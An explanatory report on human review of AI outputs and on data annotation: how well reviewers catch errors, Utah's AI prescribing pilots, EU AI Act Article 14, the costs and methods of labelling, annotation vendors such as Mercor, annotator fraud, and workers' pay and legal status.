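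The result is promising, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for other models to recognise. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so an error a model made on its own could get a green light and become more convincing. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights.

A simple warning that an AI can be wrong may help people notice its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with about 200 participants, 93% of those who received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of participants catching errors at the time.

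### Loosening review in stages in Utah

Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe medicines, with less human review as experience accumulates. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the relevant rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

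An earlier pilot, begun in January 2026, lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then a random sample of about 10%. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the programme in an April letter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

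Moving from approval to sampling is reasonable if the early reviews provide good evidence of safety. If a physician who never misses an error finds none in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If the physician catches only 44% of errors, that limit rises to nearly 7%. With 500 prescriptions, the limits fall to 0.6% and 1.4%. These limits might be acceptable for an acne cream but would be too high for a medicine such as warfarin.

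Planted errors would make each stage more informative, because the state would know how much to trust a clean record. The count should also start again after a substantial change to the model, since a new version may make different mistakes. If a weekly sample covers 10% of prescriptions, at least 90% of errors reach patients unchecked, however careful the physician is.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

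The European Union has written human review into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

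- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each caught 44% of errors, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 69%. The gain would be smaller if both found the same faces confusing.

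These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

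Article 14 covers fairly well what reviewers need to recognise errors and act on them. Its requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is weaker, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give a reviewer clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still not know whether the reviewer catches 10% or 90% of wrong outputs.

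## What human judgment costs and how annotators are managed

Developers pay for every judgment they collect, including those they later discard. The cost of a usable label therefore depends on how often annotators disagree and how many judgments are thrown away, as well as on the annotators' wages.

### The price of one usable label

Suppose a developer pays experts $60 an hour to check answers from the medical assistant, and each judgment takes 20 minutes. One judgment costs $20, and three experts judge every item, which makes $60. On 30% of items they disagree and a senior specialist decides for $40, which adds $12 on average. The developer also discards 10% of items because the question turns out to be faulty, so nine usable items have to cover the cost of ten:

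cost per usable item = (labels per item × cost per label + share adjudicated × adjudication fee) / (1 − share discarded)

This gives (3 × $20 + 0.3 × $40) / 0.9, or $80.

Collecting fewer labels per item saves the most. The effect on accuracy can be estimated by assuming that the questions are yes-or-no, the experts' mistakes are independent and the senior specialist is always right. If three experts disagree on 30% of items, each must be right about 89% of the time, and any two of them disagree on 20%.

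| Method | Cost per usable item | Final labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts, specialist settles disagreements | $80.00 | 0.1% |
| Three experts, majority vote | $66.67 | 3.5% |
| Two experts, specialist settles disagreements | $53.33 | 1.3% |
| Two experts, a third breaks ties | $48.89 | 3.5% |
| One expert | $22.22 | 11.3% |

Using one expert saves nearly $58 per item, but about one label in nine is wrong, and nobody can tell which without a second label to compare. Dropping only the third expert is better value. It saves about $27 and is both cheaper and more accurate than a majority vote of three, because the specialist spends time on the items that people find hard. If some questions mislead every expert in the same way, all five methods leave more errors than the table shows.

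Either halving the time per judgment or hiring people at $30 an hour would reduce the cost to $46.67. Both carry risks that are harder to calculate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, hurried readers approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, and cheaper annotators may not know about warfarin. Showing the expert the relevant page of a drug reference is a safer way to save time. Keeping the faulty items would save only $8 and would lower the score of every model that answered them sensibly.

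The best choice depends on what the labels are for. A budget of $80,000 buys 1,000 items at the original price, or 3,600 items with one label each, about 400 of them labelled wrongly. For training, the larger set may well be better, since random errors mostly weaken what a model learns without reversing it. But an answer key with 11% of its answers wrong would be nearly useless for comparing good models.

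### More items or more labels per item

For measuring an average, such as the mean rating of an assistant's replies, it is usually best to spread the labels over as many items as possible. Ratings vary because replies differ in quality and because raters differ from one another. With N replies and K ratings of each, the variance of the average is:

variance = (variance between replies) / N + (variance between raters) / (N × K)

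Suppose the quality of replies has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, raters' scores for the same reply have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the budget covers 1,000 ratings. Rating 1,000 replies once each gives an average score with a standard error of 0.8 points. Rating 100 replies ten times each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, because the average depends on a smaller sample of replies.

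*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern with real ratings. When researchers repeated studies that ranked several systems, the rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents.

A developer can't tell how much people disagree about an item from a single label. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of three raters will call it non-toxic 35% of the time, and a majority of 11 raters will still do so 25% of the time. For a question like this, the developer needs to know how opinion is split, which takes many raters per item.

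Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to look for the best way to divide a fixed labelling budget between more items and more raters per item. They based the simulated labels on five sets of real ones, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. Model A gave each label as often as people did, and model B did the same with some noise added. The team then tested which combinations of items and raters made it possible to detect reliably that A was better, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item.

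On every dataset, at least one scoring method could distinguish the models with 1,000 labels or fewer. The smallest sufficient set of labels almost always involved more than ten raters per item, whereas developers commonly use one to five. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best split between items and raters depends on the scoring method. More items help most when a model only has to match the majority's label, while more raters help most when it has to match the whole range of opinion.

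The figure of 1,000 labels is a best case because it applies to the most favourable scoring method on each dataset. Real models also make systematic mistakes, unlike the noise added in the simulation. The simulation treated every label as independent, although a strict rater tends to be strict about everything. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for such habits and finds that reliable results then need larger budgets, although adding responses per item is still an efficient way to use them.

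For the medical assistant, this suggests two different designs. To check whether the assistant's replies about drug interactions are correct, the developer should use many questions and have one or two pharmacists review each reply. To find out whether the replies are too alarming, the developer should use fewer questions and have more than ten patients read each reply.

### Choosing which items people see

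The number of labels can also vary from item to item. *BUOCA* (2019) describes a system that predicts how many online workers an item needs. In its examples, one worker is enough for a plainly worded tweet, while a more ambiguous tweet needs the majority vote of seven workers.

Active learning also chooses which items to label. A model trained on the labels so far picks the items whose labels would improve it most, usually those it predicts with the least confidence. Suppose a program scores answers for risk from 0 to 1,000, and experts consider every answer above some unknown score unsafe. Each time experts label an answer from the middle of the range where the cutoff can lie, they halve that range, so ten labels narrow it to about one point. With randomly chosen answers, it would take around a thousand. MIT's course page *Growing or Compressing Datasets* states that, in simple cases like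 this, the error shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ with n well-chosen labels and to 1/n with n random ones.

Real tasks rarely have a single cutoff. Retraining a large model after every label also costs too much, so developers label items in batches. Active learning is weakest at the start, when the model has had too little training to choose items well. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), which studies searches for rare categories, notes that even a budget of 200 labels is difficult for active learning. Its tests use batches of ten and take the answers from existing labels, so the savings they measure don't account for annotators' mistakes.

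Google reported a much-quoted saving in 2025. joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises the method:

1. A language model labels a large pool of data, with few or no solved examples to guide it.
2. A program groups similar items and finds places where the two labels overlap, which suggests that the model is confused.
3. Experts label items from these places.
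4. Developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels, look for new disagreements and repeat until the model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, stops improving.

The comparison models learned from about 100,000 labels by crowdworkers. The new method used 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, which is 220 to 400 times fewer. The 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems. With the new method, a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55–65% better than before. That gain is relative, so plenty of disagreement can remain. For example, a kappa of 0.35 would rise to about 0.56.

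The experiment changed both who labelled and which items they labelled. Some of the gain must come from replacing crowdworkers with experts, and comparing the results with those from a few hundred randomly chosen expert labels would show how much. Costs also fall by less than the number of labels. At $80 each, 450 expert labels would cost $36,000, the same as 100,000 crowd labels at 36 cents each. Experts probably need much less than 20 minutes for simpler material, but the saving in money is still proportionally far smaller than the saving in labels.

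Items a model is uncertain about are often hard for people to label too, so selecting them can increase the need for adjudication. If the share of items needing adjudication doubled to 60%, the cost in the opening example would rise from $80 to $93. Selecting by uncertainty also misses errors the model makes with high confidence, as it does in the review of live outputs. Developers should therefore reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen items, which they also need for an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

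### Letting a model label first

Many developers now have an AI model label everything and ask people to check only the labels that look doubtful. *ACT as Human* (2025) tests a version in which a model also reviews the labels for likely errors. The "ideal" human budget, meaning the share of items people check, equals the first model's error rate. If that model labels 85% of 10,000 items correctly, people would check 1,500 of them. At $80 per item, this would cost $120,000 instead of $800,000 for all 10,000.

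The critic doesn't identify the wrong labels perfectly, so with the ideal budget, models trained on the resulting labels lost some accuracy on all six datasets. Adding 10% to the budget nearly removed the loss on four datasets and reduced it on the other two. The developer also has to pay to label a random sample first to learn the error rate.

Pre-labelling means showing annotators the model's label and asking them to accept or correct it. It can save time, but it also causes anchoring, in which people's answers move towards the first one they see. In 2025 Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara gave 410 crowdworkers subjective labelling tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but workers adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed. Language models also scored significantly better against the resulting labels.

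The second effect matters more for reliability, because a model can appear to improve when the reference labels have only shifted towards its own. Wrong marks influenced the Greek teachers in the same way. A reasonable safeguard is to hide the model's label from annotators on a random 5–10% of items and compare the results. For test sets, it is better to hide it on every item. Developers can then use the independent labels to correct the model's average error statistically.

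### The companies that supply annotators

Large developers usually buy human judgment from companies that recruit and manage annotators. The best-documented of these in 2026 is Mercor, founded in 2023. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that Mercor's gross revenue, which is what customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

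Larger figures in circulation are annualised by multiplying a recent month by twelve. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor reached an annualised $3 billion at the end of October, up from $2 billion in June. The company has not yet earned that much in a year.

Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same financial documents. If that share applied to the medical example, a developer would pay about $90 for an hour that earns an expert $60, and the usable item would cost $120 instead of $80. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% by 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue, although part of the change would come from selling products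 that need less human work.

Advertised pay for experts can be very high, but average earnings are more modest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each, though many of them presumably work only an hour or two a day. Foody writes that the company's network has more than five million experts, so fewer than 1% of them earn money on a typical day.

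Mercor depends heavily on a few customers. According to Weinberg and Hornstein, about 91% of its revenue comes from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reports that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach in the spring. Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but it gave that forecast to investors while raising money. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an office in Asia to attract more customers, including Chinese developers.

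The available revenue figures for its two main rivals are older. Moreau's *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026) puts Surge AI's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) gives 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale AI, and reports that Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale. Customers evidently believed that Surge's labels were better, but confirming this would require an independent comparison of the two companies' error rates.

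A data supplier can lose customers quickly when its ownership changes. Palazzolo and Weinberg report in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that Meta agreed in 2025 to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI then stopped buying labels from Scale because a competitor owned so much of it. A data supplier learns what its customers are trying to improve, so they have good reason to care who owns it. Annotators bear much of the risk, because their work can end when one company stops buying from another.

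### How companies recruit, train and check annotators

A company recruiting annotators first checks their claimed expertise through documents, an interview or a test. Mercor, for example, has used an AI interviewer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave applicants trial tasks and compared their work with its researchers' own judgments. The rough thresholds were 75% agreement with the researchers, both on labels for sensitive content and on comparisons, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written answers. Such a test also favours people who share the researchers' views.

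New annotators then read the guidelines and practise on items with known answers. Good training explains each mistake and includes borderline cases, such as an answer that mentions bleeding but calls it unlikely. If several careful people make the same mistake, the problem is probably in the guideline, which should be changed before more people follow it.

While annotators work, companies track their speed, their agreement with each other and their accuracy on gold items. All three measures can mislead. A slow annotator may be looking things up, and one who often disagrees with the group may be the only member with the relevant expertise, such as a pharmacist. Paying per task encourages annotators to rush, while paying by the hour means the company must decide how long careful work should take.

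In an audit, a senior annotator relabels a random sample of items, ideally without seeing the original labels, which could anchor their judgment. Auditing 5% of items at $40 each adds only about $2 to the cost of a usable item. But such small samples are as poor a measure of an individual annotator's accuracy as a handful of gold items, so a company that uses them to decide whom to drop will lose many good annotators.

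Developers who buy labels should also run their own audit. The supplier has an incentive to report high quality, and may measure it with gold items that its annotators have learned to recognise. Buyers can check for most of the problems described here if they ask for each annotator's anonymous identifier, individual labels and time spent, because these problems are not visible in a file of final labels.

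### Fraud and hidden use of chatbots

High pay and remote work attract people who lack the skills they claim. Some borrow or buy a qualified person's account, some open several accounts, and others click at random. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported that internal Scale AI documents about work for Google in 2023 and 2024 described large amounts of "spam" from unqualified contributors, including gibberish, incorrect information and chatbot-generated text. Scale called the article inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that people submitted bad work, but they don't show how much of it reached Google.

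Secret use of chatbots is harder to detect because the work looks competent. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the text and the workers' keystrokes that 33–46% had used a language model. The study included only 44 workers, so the range understates the uncertainty. Chatbots are also especially convenient for summarising, and they help less when workers only have to choose between two answers.

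A larger study by some of the same researchers estimated that about 30% of workers on another platform used a language model for summaries when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste roughly halved the rate. Texts written with a language model were of high quality but more alike, which is harmless if a developer only wants fluent summaries but defeats the purpose of paying people to find out how they differ.

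Hidden chatbot use is particularly damaging to methods that rely on annotators making independent mistakes. Suppose each of three annotators has a 30% chance of copying the same chatbot's answer. On 22% of items, at least two will copy it, and the majority vote will return the chatbot's answer regardless of what the third annotator thinks. The copying will also inflate agreement between annotators. If the chatbot is also the model under test, its score will rise too.

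Programs for detecting AI-written text make mistakes, and a false accusation can cost an annotator their income. Companies can get better evidence by talking briefly with the annotator about the work, or by including gold items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. An annotator who repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as a chatbot has probably copied them. Companies can also permit AI tools for suitable tasks and record when people use them, which gives honest annotators less reason to hide their use of them.

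### Pay and working conditions

Experts and ordinary crowdworkers face very different conditions. In 2018 Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. These figures include unpaid time that advertised rates leave out, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that a client then rejected.

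Some outsourced labelling also exposes workers to disturbing material. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI needed labelled examples of violence and abuse to train a filter. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled these texts for the company Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The texts included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, and workers told Time the job had scarred them.

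Sama replied that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including buildings and benefits, and that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. Workers said these sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' employees seriously and had understood that workers could refuse such content without penalty. Sama ended the work eight months early.

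Better-paid annotators have little job security either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes expert work paying $150 an hour or more as precarious and done by a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people with other jobs. Projects can stop overnight. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 people from its annotation team by email and closed their access the same day, but promised to pay them until the end of their contracts or the end of November. The company said it was shifting from general annotators to specialists and planned to increase the number of specialists tenfold.

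In March 2024 Scale's platform Remotasks shut out workers in whole countries, including Kenya, at short notice. This seriously harms people who depend on the income, even if the data is unaffected.

The evidence that such conditions also make labels less accurate is weaker than critics and companies often suggest. In experiments on Mechanical Turk published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that people paid more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. A bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to the most accurate checkers of emissions figures had no effect either. But both results concern people who had already accepted the work, and low pay could still reduce quality by driving away those with better options, such as pharmacists.

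Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues blamed errors on fatigue, which is plausible, but interviews do not measure how many errors it causes. The effect of distress on errors is also unmeasured. A worker who has read descriptions of abuse all day may well judge the last ones less carefully, which would be simple to test if companies published error rates by hour and type of content. When a project ends suddenly, its annotators leave with what they learned about difficult cases, which presumably makes the next batch of labels less consistent. So far, the clearest measured damage to data comes from copied and fraudulent work.

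Because of these gaps, a developer cannot assume that fair treatment alone will produce accurate labels, or that accurate labels show that the workers were treated fairly. The lack of proof that bad treatment makes labels less accurate does not justify treating workers badly.

### Employment status and the EU Platform Work Directive

Most annotators on these platforms work as independent contractors, without a guaranteed minimum wage, paid leave or protection against dismissal. Companies argue that this suits people who choose their own hours and work for several clients. Critics reply that a company that sets the pay, writes detailed instructions and monitors every task is acting as an employer.

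In December 2024 a former worker sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had wrongly classified annotators as contractors and underpaid them. Another suit with similar claims followed in January 2025, and a third alleged psychological harm from violent and abusive material. Scale said it complied with the law and would defend itself. It also said it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. In May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into Scale's compliance with federal wage law. The same month, a worker brought a similar suit against Surge AI.

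California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company that sells labels will find it hard to argue that labelling is outside its usual business. Monitoring annotators closely to protect data quality also makes it harder for the company to show that it does not control how they work.

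The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, takes a similar approach. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers platform work done in the EU, including online work as well as delivery and taxi services, wherever the platform is based. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and EU court decisions define direction and control, so the same annotator might count as an employee in one country and not in another.

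The directive also restricts how platforms use software to manage workers, whether contractors or employees. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Only a human can decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. An annotator flagged by software for suspected chatbot use would therefore have a chance to respond. The rules don't protect people in Kenya or the Philippines who label data for European companies, though much of the lowest-paid work is done in those countries.
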